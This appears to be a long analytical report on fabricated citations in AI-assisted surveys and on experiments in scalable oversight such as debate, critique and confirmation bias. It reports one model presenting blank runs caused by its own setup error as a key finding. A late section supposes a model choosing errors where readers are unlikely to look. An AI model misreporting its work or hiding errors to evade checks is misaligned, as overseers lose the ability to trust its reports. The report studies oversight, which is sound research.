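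Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. A reader is therefore more likely to encounter one in a review, but because reviews usually cite more works, this does not show that their authors are more careless with each reference.

Few of the errors get corrected. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Some of these papers were only weeks old, but many dated from 2024 or 2025. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3 per cent of the suspect references remained after peer review.

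### Fabricated references at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has three to five researchers review each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that the conference accepted in 2025. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff checked each reference by hand.

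Ansari classed 66 of the references as completely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Two were unfinished templates, one of which listed its author as "Firstname Lastname and Others". In 33 cases, the main or secondary fault was a valid identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who only checked that the link worked would have missed the error.

The hand check should have removed most false alarms of the kind that ruined the January survey audit. Nobody knows how many fabrications the software missed, so 53 papers is a minimum. Some of the 27 mixtures would count as real works with wrong details under İlter's rules. One gives the correct title of a real paper but leaves out two authors, adds another and names the wrong conference.

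Ansari also reports that every reference combined several forms of deception, and argues that this is why reviewers missed them. But the method guaranteed this result, because Ansari, who classified the references alone, gave each one both a main and a secondary fault. The collection also cannot show how often reviewers catch fabricated references, because it excludes those that reviewers caught and authors removed before publication. It does show that even an obvious template can get past several experts, which suggests that reviewers do not routinely read reference lists.

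Ansari found one of the invented references in an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. A language model or a person may have copied it from there, so finding a fabricated reference in a paper does not prove that AI invented it for that paper.

### arXiv's rules on surveys and unchecked AI text

arXiv responded to the growing number of surveys before these audits appeared. In October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer-science section would consider survey articles and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them.

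According to the news site 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of survey articles a month and said language models had made them easy to produce. arXiv described many as "little more than annotated bibliographies". It presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing policy. It had never promised to accept surveys, but moderators had made exceptions for valuable ones and no longer had time to pick them out.

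Some computer scientists objected that preprints let authors establish priority and reach readers early, and that authors lose both benefits if they must wait for acceptance. The delay also affects careful authors who did not use AI. A survey of a fast-moving field can be out of date by the time a journal accepts it.

Peer review also misses many errors. Reviewers in the BMJ trial found about 30 per cent of the major planted errors, and most of the suspect references in the bioRxiv preprints remained after review. The rule can still reduce the number of superficial surveys, which was its stated purpose, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that a survey's citations are accurate.

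In 2026 arXiv clarified its penalties for authors who submit AI output without checking it. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv can suspend them for a year and may then require their submissions to have already passed peer review, typically for three papers. All co-authors normally share responsibility. The penalties require "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a leftover chatbot comment. An arXiv official quoted by 404 Media argued that if authors did not check what the model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

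The official's argument is reasonable, because authors who cite a non-existent paper cannot have read it. But a person must confirm each case, because the first automatic pass in İlter's re-audit flagged 49 references as likely fabrications, and 44 of them were not fabricated. The NeurIPS reference that had appeared earlier in another paper shows that even a confirmed fabrication may not have come from a chatbot.

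The penalty may also make fabricated references a less useful warning sign. Authors who fear suspension can use a reference checker to remove invented works before they submit, but any misread sources would remain. A clean reference list would then be weaker evidence that the authors had read what they cite. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of non-existent references in arXiv submissions got past moderation, but their data end before these penalties began.

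### False claims with correct references

The audits by İlter, Topaz, Zhao and Ansari test only whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues believe that real citations attached to claims they do not support are more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

Tests of AI-written reports suggest the same thing. In a deep research report with 200 citations, 6 to 26 links would be invented at the rates Rao and colleagues measured. At the rates Onweller and colleagues measured for the major commercial models, 46 to 122 citations would not support their sentences. The two teams tested different models on different questions, and, for the reasons given earlier, the second range is probably too high. Even so, a tool that removes every invented link would probably leave most of the unsupported sentences in place.

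A support check could catch the missing "convex" in the gradient descent sentence, but a checker that only looks for a passage on the same subject with the same 1/k rate would accept the sentence.

Field errors pass even a perfect support check, because the cited source does make the claim. Finding them requires searching beyond that source, as Huang and colleagues designed their checker to do. None of the four checks can detect when the survey leaves out an important study.

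## Experiments in which AI helps weaker judges

Readers who cannot assess a survey themselves could ask a second AI system to find errors in it, but they would then have to judge that system's objections. Researchers have tested whether this kind of help makes people more accurate, mostly on questions with short answers.

### People and a chatbot in 2022

Bowman and colleagues gave their non-experts two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had too little time to read in full. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

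| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Chatbot alone, best method of prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined vote of four people with the chatbot | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People who used the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone, even when it was given the best prompting. They also became overconfident on MMLU, where their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 per cent.

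The combined vote was even more overconfident. It gave its answers to 84 of the 100 MMLU questions a near-certain probability (99 per cent), but only 81 per cent of those answers were right, so they included about 16 of its 22 wrong answers. The formula for the vote multiplies the participants' probabilities as if they had reached their answers independently, although all four had consulted the same chatbot.

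### Where the gain came from

A participant could benefit from the chatbot without ever noticing a mistake, by answering the questions they know and copying its answer to the rest. Suppose people know a share k of the MMLU answers and guess the others, with a one in four chance of being right. Their unaided score then gives

k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43

If they copy the chatbot on the remaining 57 per cent, and it is right as often there as elsewhere, they will score

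0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The participants scored 75.4 per cent. The close match may be a coincidence, since the chatbot was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. But it shows that participants could have achieved the MMLU result without any skill at catching the chatbot's errors.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation bias* and suggested the same explanation. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had exposed many errors, longer conversations might have led to better answers. However, hard questions probably prompt longer conversations, so the pattern does not show that questioning was useless.

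On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference. Participants scored 76.8 per cent, whereas they would have scored about 72 per cent by copying the chatbot whenever they did not know the answer. The gap could be due to chance, but a plausible explanation is that participants checked the chatbot's answers by asking it for quotations and then searching the story for them. Readers of a survey can check its claims the same way if they have the sources.

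### How far models have moved since

Even with web access, non-experts can do much worse than specialists on technical questions. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. Non-experts with doctoral-level training in other fields spent over half an hour on each question with full web access and got 34 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent from guessing. Specialists got 65 per cent and GPT-4 got 39 per cent.

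By the end of 2025, the best models correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the questions in GPQA's Diamond subset. That figure is not directly comparable with the 65 per cent, because the subset consists of 198 questions with especially reliable answers. But on questions like these, the model's ability no longer falls between the non-expert's and the expert's, as sandwiching requires. Researchers can still run the experiment with an older or weaker model, or with harder questions, whose answers are more difficult to verify.

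### How critique and debate work

AI systems can help a weaker judge through critique or debate. Suppose a reader wants to check the survey's claim that when gradient descent runs for k steps on a smooth function, the gap to the minimum shrinks at a rate of order 1/k. The claim is false because it omits the condition that the function is convex.

In critique, a model reads the claim and the cited handbook, then writes an objection that the theorem assumes a convex function, quoting the relevant line. The reader finds the line in the handbook and sees that the survey left out the condition. The model has done the hard parts, picking this claim out of several hundred sentences and recognising that the condition matters, so the reader only has to compare two sentences.

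A single critic can also object to a true claim, and a non-expert may not know how to answer the objection. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model defends the claim. It might cite the textbook section headed "Gradient descent for smooth functions". The critic replies that the section assumes convexity, and gives an example of a smooth function on which the method gets stuck. The defender says that a 1/k rate is also known for non-convex functions. The critic answers that this result applies to the steepness of the function, not the gap to its minimum. The reader now has to settle only whether the 1/k rate without convexity applies to the gap or to the steepness.

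Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Each false reply gives the opponent something new to attack, and the judge needs to follow only the last disputed step. Debaters can also cite work that the survey omits. If the survey claimed that no gradient method beats a 1/k convergence rate, a debater could point to Nesterov's 1983 paper.

The method can fail if the last step is still too hard for the judge, or if a long argument contains a flaw that the opponent cannot find. It also requires the models to disagree about a claim, so it will not test a false sentence that both accept.

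There is some evidence that critiques help people find errors in a text. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people who read a model's critiques of a summary found about 50 per cent more flaws than without help. This task resembles checking a survey, but it did not require deep specialist knowledge.

### Recent tests of debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as how US policy in the 1970s treated supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, so a participant read at most about 600 words.

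Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The gain is less impressive than it looks. Each experiment had roughly 100 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so judges who had read a debate were not clearly more accurate than chance. The debate group also started 10 points below the comparison group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase had a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of an effect. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

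When AI models acted as the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Models can also cooperate to settle a dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which two models with different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and each may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then judges the outcome. It was right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after a standard debate.

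A simplified version of their formula shows why. Let T be the share of disputes in which both models end up with the true answer, D the share that stay unresolved, and q the chance that the judge picks the right side of an unresolved dispute. The judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the models agree, so

accuracy ≈ T + qD

In a standard debate nobody may concede, so D = 1 and accuracy equals q, which is one half for a judge who can only guess. If cooperating models agree on the truth in half of the disputes, agree on the wrong answer in a quarter and leave a quarter unresolved, the same judge will be right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent of the time.

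In this example, the judge becomes more accurate by trusting the models when they agree, without getting any better at judging. That trust is safe only if the models rarely agree on something false. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions honestly. They tested only questions on which the two models initially disagreed and at least one was right, so the test excluded any misreading that both models shared from the start.

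Stronger systems may also be harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared four oversight games. That research found that debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but that success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Someone who checks a survey has already read its claims. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can still judge an AI system's answer fairly when they have seen it and know the system is usually right. They used two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

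In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with a GPT-3.5 model. They spent about seven minutes on each question and could not use outside sources. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered three of each person's four correctly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a debate with one turn per side.

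People were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after the conversation, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always copying the model. The model gave each of the 192 participants one wrong answer, and 72 of them (37.5 per cent) still reached the right one. The overall score implies that participants also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, so they lost more by disagreeing with it than they gained.

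Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several questions. A model that contradicts itself less would give them fewer such clues.

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy, but it made them less inclined to follow the model. On average, a conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 2.9 if they had read both arguments and by about 5 if they had not. Those who had read both were also right more often when the model was wrong. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but it is some evidence that seeing the opposing case helps people resist a false claim.

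The second study gave 106 freelancers more time and access to the web. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then searched online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", for example, the list included looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

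The group with the list scored 73 per cent and the group without it 74, a difference that chance could explain. In the first wave of participants, the list appeared to make people slightly less accurate. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested points would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

Despite roughly 16 hours of research per person, neither group beat the 75 per cent it could have scored by copying GPT-4's answers. After searching, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have found support for some details of the answer and taken it as support for the conclusion. Someone who confirms a date and an author's name in a technical survey could likewise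 become too confident in the survey's conclusions.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73 per cent. Their scores varied much more, and two people scored 87.5 and 89.6 per cent, higher than anyone in the main study. The group is too small to show that the AI's answer held good researchers back, but the results suggest that future experiments could usefully include a condition in which people investigate a question before they see the survey's answer.

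### Errors with an expert's explanation

A judge can reject a false argument for the wrong reason. Most oversight experiments cannot detect this because their answer keys record only which answer is right. *FindTheFlaws*, which AAAI published in March 2026, adds explanations of the errors or their locations. It has five collections:

| Collection | Size | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
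| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions | GPT-4 altered a step in an expert's solution, and the researchers checked the change |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 questions | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and experts revised most of them |
| Python650 | 648 programs | GPT-4 added a subtle bug to about half |
| Adversarial MedQA | 222 questions | GPT-4 made the errors itself, and clinicians described them |
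| CELS | 452 arguments | Models argued for both answers to questions in law, surgery and Lojban, and experts marked each sentence |

For the GPQA collection, the researchers told the experts to make errors that would fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. A planted error in a survey should do much the same, although each solution in the collection concerns a single question.

Recognising that an argument is flawed was easier than naming the flaw. On the GPQA collection, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models tested at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error. In the medical collection, a single clinician identified only 34 per cent of the errors, and almost all the models did better. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

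Because the models differ in ability, a researcher can use a weak one as the judge, a stronger but imperfect one as the system it supervises, and the experts' annotations as the answer key. For example, Llama 3.3, often the weakest model tested, could be the judge. If it starts to reject a flawed solution after reading a stronger model's critique, the annotations show whether it identifies the real error or merely accepts that there is one.

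Using a weak model as the judge is much cheaper than hiring people, and researchers can repeat the experiment thousands of times. But a weak model is an imperfect substitute for a lay reader, because it was trained on far more text than a person reads and does not get bored. The debate experiments by Carro and colleagues also suggest that people and models can respond differently to the same kind of help, so a method that works for Llama still needs to be tested with people.

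The CELS collection comes closest to a survey because experts judged every sentence. They disagreed on 890 of its 4,843 sentences (18 per cent), which the researchers excluded from the tests. A survey's reader cannot exclude the sentences on which experts would disagree.

### Steering a document before a model writes it

Non-experts can also be involved before the model writes anything. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a user starts with a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website. The system splits the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, or to answer that they don't know or don't care. The model then writes a specification, and the researchers count how many of the user's intended requirements it contains.

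With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requirements met rose from 35.9 per cent after an ordinary conversation to 55.4 per cent with the structured questions. The paper's headline figure of a 54 per cent improvement is this relative increase. Ordinary conversation was an unusually weak baseline for Gemini, which had met 46.4 per cent of requirements with no conversation. The gains over ordinary conversation were 17 percentage points for GPT-5 and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

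In this study, a language model that could see the intended requirements played most of the "non-experts", and another model scored the main results. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases. The scores rose as the interaction went on, but this test included no comparison with another method.

Structured questions could help users specify a survey's scope, such as which years or patient groups to cover. They would do less to prevent false statements, because users' answers can establish what website they want but not what the literature found.

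### Noticing an error without acting on it

People may doubt an AI system's judgement without changing their own. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten scales from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points. They told participants that the system could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

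Participants disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted scores and 10 per cent of the correct ones. The share of errors they noticed rose from 29 per cent when the score was two points off to 55 per cent when it was four points off. But they revised their own ratings in only 21 per cent of cases with a planted score and 17 per cent of cases with a correct one.

This reluctance to change ratings was often sensible, because the errors were in the AI's scores and a participant who spotted one usually had no reason to change their own. It did more harm when the AI was right and the participant wrong. In a biology video, the system correctly pointed out that the narrator had placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, an error all 12 participants had missed in their first ratings. Average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after participants saw the AI's unaltered scores. However,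 Dong and colleagues had no group that rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A survey reader who does nothing leaves the survey's claim in place, whereas the participants kept their own ratings by default. The reluctance to make changes that protected participants from bad advice would leave a false sentence uncorrected, even after the reader had begun to doubt it. An experiment on surveys should therefore record whether people correct the text or change a decision, as well as whether they mark a sentence as doubtful.

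### From short answers to a survey

None of these experiments gave people a long technical survey, its sources and an AI assistant. Most used questions with two or four possible answers, so participants knew what was in dispute. Someone checking a survey first has to find the doubtful claims. A critic can do this, but a debate can begin only after someone has objected to a claim.

A survey also takes more work to check. At seven minutes per claim, as in the first confirmation-bias study, checking 400 claims would take about 47 hours. Readers will have to rely on AI to choose which claims to check, and they will miss any errors it overlooks.

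Survey readers have no answer key, so unlike the participants in the 2022 experiment, they do not find out after a check which answers were right. They could use a poor checker for months without discovering how often it misleads them.

Carro and colleagues summarise earlier research in which debate helped judges most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge had not read. Without such a text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Surveys suit these methods better than exam questions do in this respect, because most readers have not read the sources and a debater can quote them. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect help with source errors than with field errors, which may depend on how specialists weigh conflicting papers.

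### Better judgement or misplaced trust?

An AI checker improves a survey only if the reader can tell the checker's good objections from its bad ones. In the test with hidden claims, the doctoral students accepted about 80 per cent of an AI agent's valid corrections and 17 per cent of its mistaken ones. Suppose a survey has 400 claims, 20 of them false, and a checker objects to 14 of the false claims and 19 of the true ones. At the students' rates, a reader would correct about 11 errors and make about 3 true claims false, leaving about 12 false claims.

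The non-experts in the first confirmation-bias study reached the right answer in about 82 per cent of cases when the model was right, but the wrong answer in 62.5 per cent of cases when it was wrong. A reader who treated objections the same way would correct about 12 errors and make about 12 true claims false, so the survey would still contain about 20 false claims.

The comparison is rough because some of the non-experts had favoured the wrong answer before they saw the model's, and they had no sources to consult. A reader who can open the cited paper might reject many more of the bad objections. But the example shows how a checker can find 70 per cent of the errors in a survey without making it more accurate.

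Research on other tasks also gives reason for caution. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. When a lay reader uses a strong AI checker, the AI is usually better at the task.

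Readers may do well to follow a second machine that checks the survey if it is more accurate than they are and makes different errors from the system that wrote it. But they are then trusting the checker, so someone has to measure how accurate it is. The case that AI improves people's own judgement is strongest when it gives them something they can verify, such as a quotation they can find in the source or two passages that contradict each other. An experiment can separate improved judgement from trust in the checker by comparing readers' corrections with those they would make if they accepted every objection unread. If readers do no better than that, they are adding nothing to the checker's judgement.

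## What the results imply for supervising AI research assistants

Besides writing surveys, AI research assistants choose methods, write code, analyse data and draft conclusions. Few controlled tests have yet measured how well people supervise that work, so it matters whether the survey results apply to it.

The argument that they do starts from the fact that research assistants produce long technical texts that their users cannot fully check. A survey should be easier to check than new research because its facts are already published, whereas a new result has no earlier source to compare it with. So if people find a share s of the errors in surveys and a share n of the errors in new research,

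n ≤ s

If supervision works no better on new research than on surveys, then poor results on surveys imply poor results on new research. Good results on surveys imply much less, because supervision could still work anywhere from equally well to not at all on new research. Tests on surveys can therefore show that supervision is too weak for new research, but they can't show that it is strong enough.

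The inequality holds only under three conditions, each of which can fail: the same people make the same effort, the errors are similar, and nothing about research makes its errors easier to find.

### What users check

Many researchers already rely on such tools. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. They use language models for tasks including literature review, writing and coding.

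In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) had 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, think aloud while they used AI tools to explore literature close to their own topics. All 15 relied on shortcuts, such as trusting a paper because they knew its authors. Eight also re-checked details like names, years and citations by hand, often more than once. Seven noted that the tools' answers sound equally confident whether or not a question has a clear answer, which makes it hard to tell which statements most need checking.

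Checking that a cited paper exists won't reveal whether it has anything to do with the claim. One participant had encountered this problem: "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." Newcomers to a field also can't rely on recognizing authors they trust. Gautam and Choi did not measure how many errors participants caught, and people may check more carefully when someone is watching.

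A researcher who runs a project usually knows more about it than a survey's reader does and may spend months on it, which could make n larger than s. But the specialists who judged hidden claims on their own topics still accepted many false ones, so expertise alone does not remove the problem.

Models' research output also still contains faults that someone has to find. In November 2026, Epoch AI published its grading of six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

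An earlier round in October gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65 per cent of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because a person would still have to find and fix each mistake.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The result looked plausible in the write-up, and a reader would have to open the raw outputs to see that the answers were blank. Epoch's staff, who graded the work, knew what good work looked like, and because no errors were planted, there is no way to tell from their grading what they missed.

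### When research is easier to verify

Some research is easier to verify than any survey. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. The checked version is in Lean, a language in which a program tests every logical step, so nobody has to read the written proof to confirm the reasoning.

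Lean would also catch the missing word in the gradient descent example. Without "convex" the theorem is false, so Lean would reject any attempted proof. But it would accept a theorem with an unnecessary assumption, or one that defines a term in an unintended way. Someone who understands the problem still has to read the formal statement and its definitions.

Running an AI assistant's code is only a limited check on its work. Kong and colleagues note that AI-written code can run while carrying out the wrong algorithm. Even correct code leaves room for error. *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, from the Center for Open Science, points out that reasonable choices about how to define variables and prepare data can lead to different conclusions.

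*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows where AI-assisted studies go wrong, based on 280 complete research runs. The system it tested carries out social science studies with existing data, such as health surveys and a population register from Qing-dynasty China. In the automatic version, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything without stopping. In the full version, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper.

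Three experts judged each study. The automatic version failed in 72 of 100 runs, and the full version failed in 16 of 100. The table sorts the failed runs by their most serious problem.

| Main problem | Automatic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Question that the data cannot answer | 17 | 4 |
| Data handling or code | 1 | 1 |
| Unsound causal reasoning | 15 | 5 |
| Fabricated references or facts | 21 | 3 |
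| Text that misreports the results | 18 | 3 |

Only 2 of the 88 failures were mainly about data handling or code, so rerunning the code would have exposed very few of them. More than half of the automatic version's failures involved fabrications or text that did not match its evidence, which are also common faults in surveys. This supports using surveys as a test, at least for that part of research.

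The drop from 72 to 16 overstates how much the studies themselves improved. Zhu and colleagues count a run as a success if a person stopped it because of a flaw. In the full version, 35 studies failed the experts' test of causal reasoning but only 16 runs counted as failures, so people must have stopped at least 19 flawed studies. That is useful oversight, but the failure rate doesn't show how many sound studies people also stopped, and a person who rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how people made these decisions. Nobody told the experts which version they were judging, but they could have recognized the full version when a record ended with a refusal, because only that version could produce one.

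Another 80 runs tested the two safeguards separately, with 20 runs in each condition. Four runs failed with both safeguards, 7 with fixed programs alone, 9 with human approval alone, and 14 with neither. On average, human approval lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points and fixed programs lowered it by 30, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. So despite the paper's title, the evidence is firmer for fixed programs than for human attention.

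In one case, the human approval step required judging how serious a failed statistical test was. The system tried to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This method works only if inflammation was changing in parallel in the two groups beforehand, and a standard test showed that it wasn't. Early drafts played this down and suggested repairs. Later rounds of AI review treated it as a serious flaw, and the person in charge refused to approve the paper. The test result was easy to see, but a non-expert might not have known that it invalidated the comparison.

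The automatic version failed in 22 of 25 runs on the Qing-dynasty register, compared with 50 of 75 on the three better-known datasets. Research on unfamiliar material may therefore contain more errors to begin with.

### Errors that start in the literature

Literature work usually comes early in a project, so its errors can affect the choice of question, method and comparison. Suppose a project depends on 20 claims from a survey, each with a 5 per cent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is

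1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

If the researcher catches 30 per cent of false claims, the chance that at least one remains is 51 per cent. Catching 60 per cent lowers that chance only to 33 per cent.

Later work will correct some of these errors. A researcher who believes the gradient descent sentence without "convex" may apply the method to a non-convex function and see it get stuck. But a researcher who believes that no gradient method beats a rate of 1/k has no reason to look for Nesterov's faster one, so no experiment will reveal the mistake. Errors that discourage people from trying something are therefore especially likely to survive, as are omissions.

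*Writing literature reviews with AI*, by Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), shows that a survey can depend heavily on which papers it includes. The team compared six AI-assisted versions of one review, on how food systems become more sustainable. The researchers and the model Claude each chose the 31 papers they judged most relevant from the same 280. The two lists had six papers in common, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

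Claude then wrote a review from each list with the same prompt. Its own list led to a politically neutral account built around the field's dominant theory, while the researchers' list led to a critical one that stressed power and colonial history. Nobody had asked for either slant, and a reader who saw only one version would not know that the other was possible.

The review based on the researchers' list also left out 11 of the 31 papers without any warning. One researcher needed eight hours to work them back in, longer than it would typically take to draft a review from existing notes. Anyone with the list of assigned papers could have found the omission by comparing it with the references. Lahlou and colleagues' conclusion that users can correct most such faults only if they know the field well enough to notice them is therefore too strong for this fault. But someone had to read the missing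 papers to decide what they added.

Saadi Lahlou also kept quiet about a lesser-known theory that fitted the team's data well, to see whether it would come up in the review process. It did not, even though three other researchers and several AI tools had worked on the literature.

The text also became more political each time Lahlou asked Claude to improve it, until Lahlou asked for a milder version. A user who doesn't know the field would have had trouble telling whether the changes brought the review closer to the literature.

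The comparison covers one topic, and the researchers judged versions they had edited themselves. The two people who rated all 280 papers agreed only modestly on relevance (a kappa of 0.31), so disagreement with Claude does not always mean Claude was wrong.

### Errors chosen to escape notice

The survey experiments mostly concern accidental errors, or errors that experimenters planted without studying how a particular reader checks. But a model could also learn to place errors where its users are unlikely to look, for instance if training rewarded answers that people approved of.

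Suppose a survey has 300 claims, 15 of them false by accident, and a reader checks 30 at random and recognises 60 per cent of the false ones among them. The reader has a 6 per cent chance of finding any given false claim, and a chance of 1 − 0.94¹⁵, or about 60 per cent, of finding at least one. If the survey has only one false claim, which the model chose because a decision depends on it, the reader has a 6 per cent chance of finding it. If the model can predict that the reader will check only numbers and references, it can put the error elsewhere, and the chance falls to zero.

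Recall on ordinary errors is therefore weak evidence of recall on errors chosen to escape detection. *FLAWS*, the benchmark that kept only planted errors a model had failed to find, gives some idea of the difference, since recall there was lower than in most other tests. In a closer test, people or models would study how readers check a survey and then plant errors in it. The test should include field errors and omissions, because a model trying to mislead a non-expert would have little reason to use an error that a citation check could expose.

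### A checking budget

Assume that a thorough check takes 20 minutes per claim, a little less than the experts who built the hidden-claim test set needed. For a survey with 300 claims, that is

300 × 20 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

The check would cost $3,000 at $30 an hour, roughly what the doctoral students in that test earned. Kong and colleagues cite a system that generated whole papers for about $15 each. The social science system finished a study in 20 to 25 minutes, about as long as one of these checks takes.

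Few users will spend 100 hours checking a survey, so most will have to check a sample. Ten hours is enough to check 30 random claims, which can reveal a very bad survey but is too few to confirm that a survey is good. If a reader who never makes mistakes checks 30 and finds nothing wrong, the survey could still plausibly contain up to 27 false claims. For a reader who recognises only 60 per cent of false claims, the figure is almost 50.

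The table compares four ways to get more from the same time.

| Practice | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by risk | Costly errors of any type that the reader can recognise | Errors in claims that look safe |
| Hidden claims with known answers | Careless or unqualified checkers | Errors in the survey itself |
| Auditing disagreements between checkers | Errors that at least one checker notices | Errors that all the checkers miss |
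| A quoted passage for each claim | Fabricated references and many source errors | Field errors, omissions and quotations out of context |

### Sampling by risk

A reader can rank claims by how much harm each minute of checking is likely to prevent:

p × c × r / t

Here p is the chance that the claim is false, c the working time lost by relying on it if it is false, r the chance that the reader will recognise the error, and t the time the check takes. Suppose a claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false and would waste 20 working days if it were. If the reader has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the error and the check takes 20 minutes, each minute of checking saves an average of 0.03 days. A figure with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong might waste only half a day, but if the reader can check it in five minutes with a 90 per cent chance of recognising the error, each minute saves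 an average of 0.027 days, almost as much as for the first claim.

If the 30 riskiest claims include 8 of the 15 false ones, a reader who recognises 60 per cent of the false claims they check will find about five. The same reader would find about one by checking 30 claims at random.

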